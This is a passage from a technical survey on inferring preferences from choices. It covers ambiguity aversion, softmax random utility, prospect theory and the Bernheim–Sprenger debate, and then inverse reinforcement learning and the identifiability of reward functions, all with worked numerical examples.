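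Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. Economists call unknown odds ambiguity, and multiple-prior models explain the dislike of it by giving the agent a set of probability distributions. Under one such model, maxmin expected utility, the agent values each bet by its least favourable distribution. Someone who thinks the urn may contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60 then values the bet on red at 1/3 of the prize's utility and the bet on black at 0. They value the bet on black or yellow at 2/3 and the bet on red or yellow at only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. These values match Ellsberg's choices.

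*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same pattern can appear in purchases. Of three states, state 2 has a known probability of 1/3, and states 1 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose an agent buys payments of (2, 3, 1) in the three states at prices (1, 2, 3), and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). It spends 11 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 13, so the efficiency index is 1. But on the first occasion the agent bought more of the state 2 payment than of the cheaper state 1 payment, so it must think state 1 has a probability below 1/3. On the second occasion it bought more of the state 2 payment than of the cheaper state 3 payment, so it must think state 3 also has a probability below 1/3, and the probabilities of states 1 and 3 then can't add up to 2/3.

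A maxmin agent with linear utility could make both purchases if it thinks that state 2 has a probability of 1/3 and that states 1 and 3 each have a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. It then gives a weight of 1/2 to whichever of states 1 and 3 pays less, and 1/6 to the other. On the first occasion, the weights are proportional to the prices, so (2, 3, 1) is as good as anything else the agent could afford. The same is true of (1, 3, 2) on the second occasion.

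### Fifty budgets with unknown odds

Dembo and colleagues tested these models on data that Ahn and colleagues collected for a 2014 paper. Each of the 154 subjects divided money among the three states for each of 50 budgets. Only 20 subjects (13%) were fully consistent with any utility function, and none were fully consistent with expected utility. But most came close to being consistent with some utility function, and three quarters had an efficiency index above 0.92.

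The table shows how many subjects scored above various thresholds when the utility function had to come from a particular class. In the first two rows, the agent gives each state a probability of 1/3.

| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single probability, respecting dominance | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Weighted worst and best cases | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
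| Better of the previous two for each subject | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Upper limit for multiple-prior models | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

An agent in the second row has definite beliefs but need not average utilities. The third row generalizes maxmin by giving weight α to the worse of the two uncertain payments and 1 − α to the better one. The last row requires only that the agent treat the two uncertain states alike and respect dominance where it knows the odds. The last row's result is therefore a limit on how well any model of ambiguity with these properties could do, including models too hard to test directly.

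The averages don't show how much subjects differed. One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain payments almost every time, and so rarely exposed money to the unknown odds. The subject scored 0.94 for consistency with any utility function but only 0.66 for expected utility. Weighting the worst and best cases raised the score to 0.85, and the limit for multiple-prior models was 0.93. The model in the third row of the table fitted better than the one in the second row for 43% of subjects, worse for 45%, and equally well for the rest.

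Allowing more beliefs always improves the fit somewhat, so Dembo and colleagues tested whether multiple priors improved it by more than the added flexibility alone would. They simulated agents that respected dominance under even odds to the same degree as the real subjects but otherwise chose at random. Multiple priors improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated agents' scores, which suggests that many of the subjects were avoiding ambiguity. The poor fit of expected utility was also not due to the observer's choice of 1/3 for each state, because no other single probability did noticeably better on average.

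An earlier experiment had used the same design with 168 subjects who knew that every state had a probability of 1/3. Subjects who didn't know the odds had very similar scores, both for consistency with any utility function and for consistency with expected utility. The groups differed in which models could explain their departures from expected utility. With known odds, most of the shortfall came from contradictions and dominated choices, and dropping expected utility while keeping dominance recovered only about a sixth of it. With unknown odds, multiple-prior models could recover more than half of the shortfall for 80 of the 154 subjects, but left at least half of it as error for the other 74.

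The best-fitting α for the typical subject was slightly above 1/2, where 1/2 is expected utility and higher values mean more aversion to ambiguity. Even a precise estimate of α would not reveal what such an agent believes. The maxmin agent in the example gave weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the worse uncertain payment, the one with a known probability and the better uncertain one. It thought each uncertain state had a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and it considered only the worst case. Another agent might think any probability from 0 to 2/3 was possible and give the worst case three times as much weight as the best. Its weights would be 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for the worse payment and 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 for the better one, so it would make the same purchases despite being less certain of the odds and less averse to that uncertainty.

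## Fitting noisy choices and distorted probabilities

The efficiency index and e\* measure how inconsistent a record of choices is, but neither gives the probability that the agent will choose one option over another. An observer needs those probabilities to fit utilities by maximum likelihood. The softmax rule, which gave them in the umbrella example, follows from an assumption about the source of the inconsistency.

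### Deriving the softmax rule

A random utility model assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the highest total value, and that part of this value is hidden from the observer. The total value of option x is βU(x) + ε(x), where U(x) is the utility the observer is trying to fit and ε(x) is a random shock, drawn anew for each option in each choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists treat the shocks as circumstances the agent knows about and the observer doesn't, so the choices look random only to the observer. Other researchers use the same formula but treat the shocks as mistakes.

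Suppose the shocks follow the type I extreme-value distribution, in which the chance of a shock below z is exp(−e^(−z)). With two options, the agent takes x whenever ε(y) is less than ε(x) + D, where D = β(U(x) − U(y)). If ε(x) equals z, the chance of this is exp(−e^(−z−D)). Averaging over all values of z gives

P(x) = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)) · exp(−e^(−z−D)) dz

and substituting t = e^(−z) turns this into

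P(x) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−D))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

with t running from 0 to infinity. This is the softmax rule. With more options, the probability of x is e^(βU(x)) divided by the sum of e^(βU(y)) over everything on the menu. If the agent chose x_i from menu M_i on occasion i, the log-likelihood of the whole record is therefore

Σ_i [ βU(x_i) − log Σ_{y in M_i} e^(βU(y)) ]

In this formula, β and U appear only as a product. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data can separate them. An agent that takes the better of two options 73% of the time may care a little about the difference and choose carefully (a gap of 1 with β = 1), or care a lot and choose carelessly (a gap of 4 with β = 0.25). The umbrella fit avoided this problem by using the nuisance of carrying an umbrella as the unit of utility. Some such unit is always necessary, and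 whether one agent is "noisier" than another depends on which unit is used.

### When more risk aversion predicts more risk

The choice of unit can also spoil an estimate. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against $5 for certain. They use a standard formula for the utility of m dollars, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω = 1, where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. An agent with ω below 0.19 prefers the gamble, and one with a higher ω prefers the $5. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives these chances of gambling:

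| Risk aversion ω | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the gamble | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The model implies that, above ω = 0.75, more risk-averse agents are more likely to gamble. This happens because raising ω brings the utilities of all amounts above a dollar closer together. The $5 is ahead by 1.27 units of utility at ω = 0.75 but by only 0.22 at ω = 5, where shocks of the same size nearly obscure the difference. In effect, changing ω changes the unit of utility but leaves the size of the noise fixed.

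Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles that can be ordered by risk, unless one is better for everybody, and for any independent, identically distributed shocks. An agent that gambles a third of the time could have an ω of about 0.3 or about 2. If β is held at 1, an agent that gambles only a tenth of the time gambles less than the model allows at any ω, and the best-fitting ω is 0.75. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by moving the turning point down towards the ω at which the two options are equally good.

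They fix this by putting the noise in ω. The agent draws a slightly different level of risk aversion each time and makes the best choice for that level. It therefore gambles when it draws an ω below 0.19, and the chance of that always falls as average risk aversion rises. On experimental data from 253 people, the usual model gave an average risk aversion of 0.66 and this one gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

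A drawback of the remedy is that if every ω favours the same option, the model gives the other option a probability of zero, so a single careless choice contradicts it. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism of the usual model but argues that requiring monotonicity may be too strict, since for some pairs of gambles the strength of preference for the safer one doesn't rise steadily with risk aversion.

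### The Allais pattern

Some departures from expected utility survive any amount of noise. In 1953, Maurice Allais described two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11·u($1m) is greater than 0.10·u($5m), and the second implies the reverse. This pattern violates the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in that the first gives both options an additional 89% chance of $1 million.

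Softmax noise can't explain the Allais pattern. The difference in expected utility between the safer and the riskier option is 0.11·u($1m) − 0.10·u($5m) in both choices, so for any β the agent should take the safer option equally often in both. Moving the noise into ω doesn't help, because for any value of ω the agent ranks the safer and riskier options the same way in both choices.

### Weighting probabilities

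Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 explains the pattern by assuming that the agent replaces each probability with a decision weight. In the simplest version, a prize x with probability p contributes w(p)·u(x), where w exaggerates small probabilities. The theory also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains.

This version can value a lottery with many prizes above its largest prize. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, imagines a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes just above 1, each with a 1% chance, and a 1% chance of nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, each 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055. The 99 weights add up to more than 5, and the lottery is worth as much as receiving 6.9 for certain, over six times its largest prize.

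Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin published in 1982, prevents this by applying w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a prize is w(chance of getting at least this much) − w(chance of getting more). For prizes X > Y > Z with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q, the value of the lottery is

w(p)·u(X) + [w(p + q) − w(p)]·u(Y) + [1 − w(p + q)]·u(Z)

The weights now always add up to 1, and Wakker's lottery is worth about 0.9. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this rule in 1992, and the result is cumulative prospect theory. Their curve for gains was

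w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61. On this curve, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.09 to the weight, but going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. An agent with these weights shows the Allais pattern if $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to it as $1 million.

A decision weight need not be a belief. An agent may accept that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight of 0.42, which is w(0.5) on this curve, when heads brings the larger prize. If the prizes are swapped, heads gets the remaining 0.58, though the agent still thinks the coin is fair. Ramsey's method also gives the wrong utility for this agent. The coin would pass his test for fairness, but he would then assign a utility of 0.5 to the sum the agent finds as good as an even chance of £100, when the true figure is 0.42.

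The weights could also come from misperception. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes the curve to how people represent probabilities. If that is right, a weight is more like a distorted belief than a preference for safety, but an observer who sees only the choices can't assume either interpretation.

### Curved utility or curved weights

Researchers usually fit these theories by assuming formulas for u and w, asking people which sums for certain are as good as various bets, and searching for the parameters that come closest to the answers. Some bets can't support such a fit. Suppose an agent values a 50% chance of £100, and otherwise nothing, at £36. With power utility x^α,

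w(0.5) · 100^α = 36^α, so w(0.5) = 0.36^α.

The agent may have α = 0.5 and a weight of 0.6, so that it values each extra pound less than the last and is optimistic about the coin. Or it may have α = 1 and a weight of 0.36, so that it values every pound equally and is pessimistic about the coin.

Adding more bets with one non-zero prize doesn't help, even at other probabilities and prizes. If the value of every bet is w(p)·u(x), raising all the values to the same positive power r leaves their order unchanged, so w^r and u^r fit exactly as well as w and u. This is why Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) warned against relying on such bets. A softmax fit would still return a definite α, because raising values to a power changes the gaps between them and so the predicted error rates. But that α would come from the assumption about noise, which is probably the part of the model the observer trusts least.

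A second non-zero prize makes it possible to distinguish the two descriptions. If the coin pays £100 or £36, then under rank dependence the first description gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, which is the utility of £70.56. The second gives 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 36, or £59.04. Comparing the agent's own valuation with these two amounts will show which description fits better.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure utility without assuming a formula for either curve. In their trade-off method, the observer fixes two small reference prizes for tails, say £1 and £16, and starts with £36 on heads. The agent first names the sum x1 that makes "x1 on heads, £1 on tails" as good as "£36 on heads, £16 on tails". If w is the weight of heads,

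w·[u(x1) − u(£36)] = (1 − w)·[u(£16) − u(£1)].

It then names the x2 that makes "x2 on heads, £1 on tails" as good as "x1 on heads, £16 on tails". The right-hand side is the same as before, so

u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(£36)

and the weight has dropped out. The agent with α = 0.5 answers £64 and then £100. Its steps of £28 and £36 are equal in utility, so money must be losing its appeal. The agent with α = 1 answers £62.67 and £89.33, in equal steps of £26.67. Once the observer knows the utilities, the original £36 valuation gives the weight.

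The method works even if nobody knows the probability, as long as its weight stays the same across questions. It needs more questions than the usual methods, and errors accumulate because each answer is used in the next question. Wakker and Deneffe tried it on money and on years of life, asking 54 people to imagine choosing between two operations. Their subjects were more averse to risk with years of life than with money, but the utility curves had a similar shape, so the extra caution apparently came from larger departures from expected utility.

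### Does rank matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested rank dependence directly with lotteries that paid $24, $18 or a third sum X. They raised the $24 prize by $5 and measured how large a cut in the $18 prize would offset the increase. This cut is larger when the $24 prize has more weight. When X moves from just below $24 to above it, the $24 prize drops from best to second best, and under the usual probability-weighting curve the cut should shrink by 22% to 46%, but it changed by no more than 3% in either direction.

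A straight weighting curve would explain this, but the same subjects responded to changes in the probabilities as if the curve were bent. Bernheim and Sprenger concluded that weights depend on probabilities and not on rank. If so, the problem with many prizes should return, and splitting one prize into two slightly different ones should make a lottery more attractive. When they tested this, the lottery became less attractive, and they suggested that people dislike lotteries with more outcomes.

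Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the experiment had captured heuristics rather than preferences. Wakker developed this criticism, arguing that when only a few dollars are at stake in each comparison, people use heuristics such as ignoring whatever the two lotteries have in common. He also counted three papers that mostly found an aversion to extra outcomes, nine that mostly found the opposite, and five with no clear direction.

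Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions with nearly 700 people. They trained subjects on the probabilities, multiplied the prizes by up to 16, and included lotteries that shared no outcome subjects could ignore. On average, changes in rank still altered the trade-off by only 1% to 3%. Wakker objected that in most versions the prizes had grown but the differences between lotteries had not. He pointed to a possible effect of rank in the one version with real payments and a larger difference, $20 instead of $5. The trade-off in that version changed by about 15%, roughly twice the standard error, but in the opposite direction to the one the usual curve predicts, so the result does little to support that curve.

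Wakker is more convincing on a narrower point. Bernheim and Sprenger had also fitted a utility curve with a power of 0.941, using only bets with one non-zero prize. Straight-line utility with adjusted weights fits those data exactly as well, so the data can't determine the power. The software produced 0.941 only because it used a single family of weighting curves. According to Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, they answered that a power so close to 1 is plausible, which is true but doesn't show that their data support it. He concedes in the same note that their test of curvature didn't use this estimate, and that its results violate cumulative prospect theory, in a way he considers long known. So both sides accept that a curve fitted to two-prize lotteries can fail on three-prize ones.

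### Ten thousand gambles

Small experiments favour simple theories, because there isn't enough data to fit complicated ones. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, lists 14,711 American participants, who each received a bonus of 10% of the winnings from a gamble. Losses cost them nothing, so the data may be less reliable on losses.

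Instead of assuming formulas, Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to find the best curves that each theory allows, and tested them on pairs the networks hadn't seen. They counted how often each model picked the more popular gamble:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with weights that ignore rank | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

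Adding probability distortion to the model improved the score by less than one point, and the best weighting curve was much less bent than the classic ones. Cumulative prospect theory did better than the version without ranks on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory.

The largest gain came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative. The mixture model does this by switching between two utility curves and two weighting curves depending on the pair offered, and by giving a fixed probability to choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect. This is a problem for the softmax derivation, in which U(x) depends only on x. If the alternative changes the value, a utility function fitted on some menus may not carry over to others. Pooling people with different tastes could produce some of the same effect, and *The empirical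 adequacy of cumulative prospect theory* (2017) found that people do differ in which theory describes them. But when Peterson and colleagues adjusted the models to individuals, the mixture still had a lower average squared error than prospect theory, 0.058 against 0.063.

Scoring models only on which gamble most people choose hides much of the difference between them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) measured how well models predict the share of people who choose each gamble. On the entire dataset, including trials with feedback, prospect theory explained 45.6% of the variance and a neural network explained 73.8%. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) ran an automated search for short formulas on 8,931 of the problems. The search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory, and a prospect-theory formula scored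 82.4%, level with Peterson and colleagues' neural version. The best formula it found was only a little longer and compares the gambles by the advantage of each over the other.

In all these experiments, people could read the probabilities on the screen. For *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), a language model instead rewrote 1,000 pairs of lotteries in ordinary words, without direct references to the payoffs or probabilities, and about 31 people chose from each pair. An observer of such choices has to work out what payoffs and probabilities people read into the words, as well as how they weighted those probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe's method could measure people's utilities even if a lottery's description gave the chance of a prize only as "probably", as long as the word had the same weight in every question. But that weight would combine the probability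 people read into "probably" with their attitude to a risk of that size, and the method can't separate the two.

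## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

The gambles in the previous section ended when they paid out, but agents choose many actions mainly for what they lead to later. Someone who walks to a bus stop every morning probably does so to catch a bus, but an observer who fitted a separate utility to each action would conclude that they enjoy going to the bus stop. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs a model of how the agent takes the future into account.

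### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. Besides the lists of states and actions, the model has three ingredients:

- The **reward function** r(s, a) is the utility the agent gains at each step.
- The **transition model** p(s′|s, a) gives the probability of each next state. It depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
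- The **discount factor** β, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward loses by coming one step later. (The β in the softmax rule was a different quantity.)

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by β^t.

Take an agent with two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps it where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. It receives 1 for every step it starts in B and 0 for every step it starts in A, and β = 0.5. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. From A, the agent does best to move at once, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. These values satisfy the Bellman equation

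V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

and the sum runs over the next states s′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

This agent would never leave B, so a single careless move would contradict the model. The remedy, as with the gambles, is to add a hidden random shock to the value of each action. The agent sees its present shocks before it acts and knows that new ones will come at every step. If the shocks follow the type I extreme-value distribution, shifted to average zero, the maximum becomes

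V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

where σ sets the size of the shocks. This is the soft Bellman equation. The probability of each action then follows the softmax rule, with Q(s, a)/σ in place of βU(x).

In the example, B's value is exactly 1 higher than A's, because the agent can reach the same states from both and B's reward is 1 higher. The Q of the action that leads to B is therefore 0.5 higher than the other action's. With σ = 1, the agent chooses the action that leads to B with probability 0.62, whichever state it is in.

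Observers usually assume that the agent's own transition model is correct, which economists call rational expectations. They can then estimate the model by counting how often each action led to each state.

### Rust's nested fixed point method

Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust fitted one to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company and had to decide when to replace engines. The state was an engine's mileage since its last replacement, and the actions were keeping and replacing it. The unknowns in the reward function were the costs of running an old engine and of installing a new one. Rust's method has five steps:

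1. Estimate the transition model from the recorded states and actions.
2. Guess the unknown parameters θ of the reward function.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess. The observer starts from any V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new V and repeats. Each round shrinks the error by at least a factor of β, so the values settle on the equation's only solution, the "fixed point" in the method's name.
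4. Use the softmax rule to find the probability of every recorded action, and add up the logarithms.
5. Adjust θ to raise the total, and return to step 3 until no adjustment helps.

Suppose the observer of the two-state agent knows that the reward in A is 0, but doesn't know the reward in B, θ, and has seen the agent head for B in 73 of 100 choices. If σ = 1, the agent heads for B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5θ)). The log-likelihood of the observed choices is −60.9 for θ = 1, −58.3 for θ = 2 and −60.6 for θ = 3, so the estimate of θ is close to 2.

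Step 3 makes the method slow because the observer has to repeat it for every guess. Doing the step by simple repetition is slow when β is close to 1, and the faster standard technique takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993. The observer uses the recorded frequencies of the actions to predict what the agent will probably do later, and so can calculate future values once, before the search for θ begins. However, errors in those frequencies carry over into the estimate of θ.

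### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem of inferring rewards from sequences of actions into machine learning in 2000. They chose the reward under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. This method suits a flawless demonstrator, but real demonstrators make mistakes and care about things the observer hasn't accounted for.

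Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 Bayesian method allows for mistakes by the agent. The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, multiplies it by the softmax probability of the recorded actions, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-state example, if θ must be 1, 2 or 3 and all are equally likely at first, the 100 choices change their probabilities to about 6%, 85% and 8%. Real problems have too many reward functions to list, so the observer runs a random search that visits each one in proportion to its probability. This produces a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single estimate.

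Ramachandran and Amir use the ordinary Q in the softmax rule instead of the soft Q. Their agent makes errors now but plans as if it would make none later. In the two-state example both versions give the same probabilities, but usually they differ. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then leaves through a door. The first room has one door, the second has two, all the doors are equally good and there is no discounting. With the ordinary Q, the rooms are equally attractive, so the agent uses the single door half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With the soft Q, the second room is worth more because the agent can pick whichever of its two doors has the better shock, so the agent uses all three doors equally often.

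### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft version in a different way in 2010. The observer describes each step by a list of features, such as distance and road type for a driver, and adds up the discounted amount of each feature in the demonstrations. Many policies would produce the same expected totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random one, which has the highest causal entropy (the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over the agent's actions). This choice assumes no more regularity in the agent's behaviour than the totals require.

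Solving this problem takes one multiplier for each feature. The solution is the softmax policy from the soft Bellman equation, with the multipliers as the weights of the features in the reward function. To find the weights, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Working backwards from future values, solve the soft Bellman equation for the present weights.
2. Working forwards from the starting state, calculate the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce.
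3. Raise the weight of any feature whose predicted total is too low, and lower it if the total is too high.

In the two-state example, the only feature is being in B. An agent that starts in A and heads for B 73% of the time spends a discounted total of 0.73 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.73 steps in B. A weight of 1 on this feature gives a predicted total of 0.62, which is too low, while a weight of 2 gives 0.73, which matches the agent's behavior.

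This is the same answer as Rust's, and Rawat and Rust explain why. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed total of that feature minus the predicted total. The likelihood therefore peaks where the totals match, which is the condition Ziebart and colleagues imposed. The match is exact if the likelihood discounts later choices in the same way as later rewards. If it weights all choices equally, the two estimates can differ in a short record. The two fields independently arrived at the same probability for every action, and therefore the same likelihood.

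Economists and machine learning researchers still disagree about what the randomness represents. Economists assume that the shocks are circumstances known to the agent, so they count towards its welfare. In machine learning, the entropy term usually amounts to a preference for acting unpredictably, which Rawat and Rust doubt that people have. Choices in a single environment can't show which interpretation is right, because both lead to the same formulas.

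The methods can be useful whichever interpretation is right. Ziebart and colleagues applied theirs to Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data they had set aside. In 2024, a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

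### Many rewards for one policy

Even with unlimited data and a correct transition model, the observer can't recover the reward function from the policy alone. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a rival reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E is the average over the next state. The rival pays the agent βh(s′) extra for reaching s′ and charges it h(s′) one step later. The later charge is worth βh(s′) now, so the two cancel.

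To check this, suppose V solves the soft Bellman equation for r, and try V − h as the solution for r′. The value of action a becomes

r′(s, a) + β·E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)] − h(s) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The value of every action available in s falls by the same amount, h(s), so V also falls by h(s) and the equation holds. The softmax rule depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so the policy doesn't change. The same argument works for an agent that never makes mistakes.

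For the two-state agent, let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 2:

| State and action | True reward | Rival reward | True Q | Rival Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The table uses the ordinary Q, without shocks. Under both rewards, the agent should move in A and stay in B, and the better action's Q is higher by 0.5. But the true reward describes an agent that likes being in B, while the rival describes one that likes moving out of A and dislikes moving out of B.

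If the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" keeps the agent in A, an agent with the true reward chooses "stay" and goes to B. An agent with the rival reward would choose "move" and remain in A forever, because collecting 1 at every step is worth 2 in total, while going to B is worth 0. An observer who had inferred the rival reward would have predicted every action correctly before the swap, but would afterward predict "move" in A when the agent actually chooses "stay".

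Each choice of h gives one such rival, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for softmax agents of this type there are no others. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free, one value of h for each state. One extreme choice, h = V, makes the reward of each action σ log π(a|s), so the agent appears to take each action for its own sake, with no interest in the future.

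The discount factor is also unknown. In the two-state fit, the choice probabilities depended on β and θ only through their product, so β = 0.8 and θ = 1.25 would fit as well as β = 0.5 and θ = 2. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces the general result, that choices alone don't identify the discount factor, to Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Researchers often assume a value for β. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord instead identify it from restrictions on the reward, such as two states known to have the same reward. An example as simple as the two-state one would need more than that.

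### How the ambiguity depends on the behaviour model

The set of rival reward functions depends on how the observer thinks the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived this set for each of the three usual assumptions. They let the reward also depend on the next state, written R(s, a, s′), which reveals two separate sources of ambiguity.

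One transformation is potential shaping, which adds βh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. The other, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. A ticket that pays 10 half the time and a ticket that always pays 5 are equivalent in this sense. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to results that never happen.

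These two sources explain what went wrong after the swap. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies under any transition model. If the rival reward function had given 1 for arriving in B from A, the agent would still have gone to B. The rival failed because it rewarded choosing "move" instead. Before the swap, "move" in A always led to B, so the observer couldn't tell these two rewards apart.

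| Assumed behaviour | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | What the observer recovers for the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with the ordinary Q | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Softmax with the soft Q (maximum causal entropy) | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |

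A noisy agent is more informative than a perfect one, which shows only which action is best, because the frequency of the noisy agent's mistakes shows how much worse it considers each alternative. The last row also applies only if the agent sometimes takes each of several equally good actions. If it always takes the same one, the observer can't recover even the full set of optimal policies.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

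Economists most often solve this by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, which supplies the n missing numbers. If the observer knows that "stay" has a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, h must be 0 in both states, and only the true reward is left.

But the assumption has to be right. An observer who assumed that staying gives no reward in either state would infer exactly the rival reward in the table. That reward would fit the data perfectly, so the data could not reveal the error. The assumption is most believable when the action with the known reward ends the process. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serialized fiction. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, which fixes the value of quitting and lets the researchers separate enjoyment of the present episode from curiosity about later ones.

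Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. A rival reward function must then add the same amount to every action in a state. In the two-state example, this requires h(A) = h(B), so only a constant remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either, depending on the action.

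This assumption is also partly testable. If the two-state agent headed for B 62% of the time from A but 80% of the time from B, no state-only reward would fit its choices, because under such a reward the advantage of reaching B next is the same from both states.

Justin Fu and colleagues built the idea into a neural network method in 2018. One part of their network represents the reward and another absorbs the βh(s′) − h(s) terms. They tested it on a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, but one retrained on the recovered reward learned to crawl. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend only on the state. This excludes many economic rewards, which also depend on the action, since buying something costs money whatever state the buyer is in.

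### Watching the agent in several environments

Instead of assuming part of the reward, the observer can change the environment. Each environment leaves its own free function h, but a rival survives only if it explains the agent's behaviour in all of them. With two environments, the difference between the rival and the true reward must satisfy

β·E₁[h₁(s′)] − h₁(s) = β·E₂[h₂(s′)] − h₂(s)

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two transition models. This is nk equations in only 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the equations force at least one of the functions to be constant, the reward is identified up to a constant. The original two-state environment and the one with the swapped actions meet this condition, so an observer who watched the agent in both could rule out every rival.

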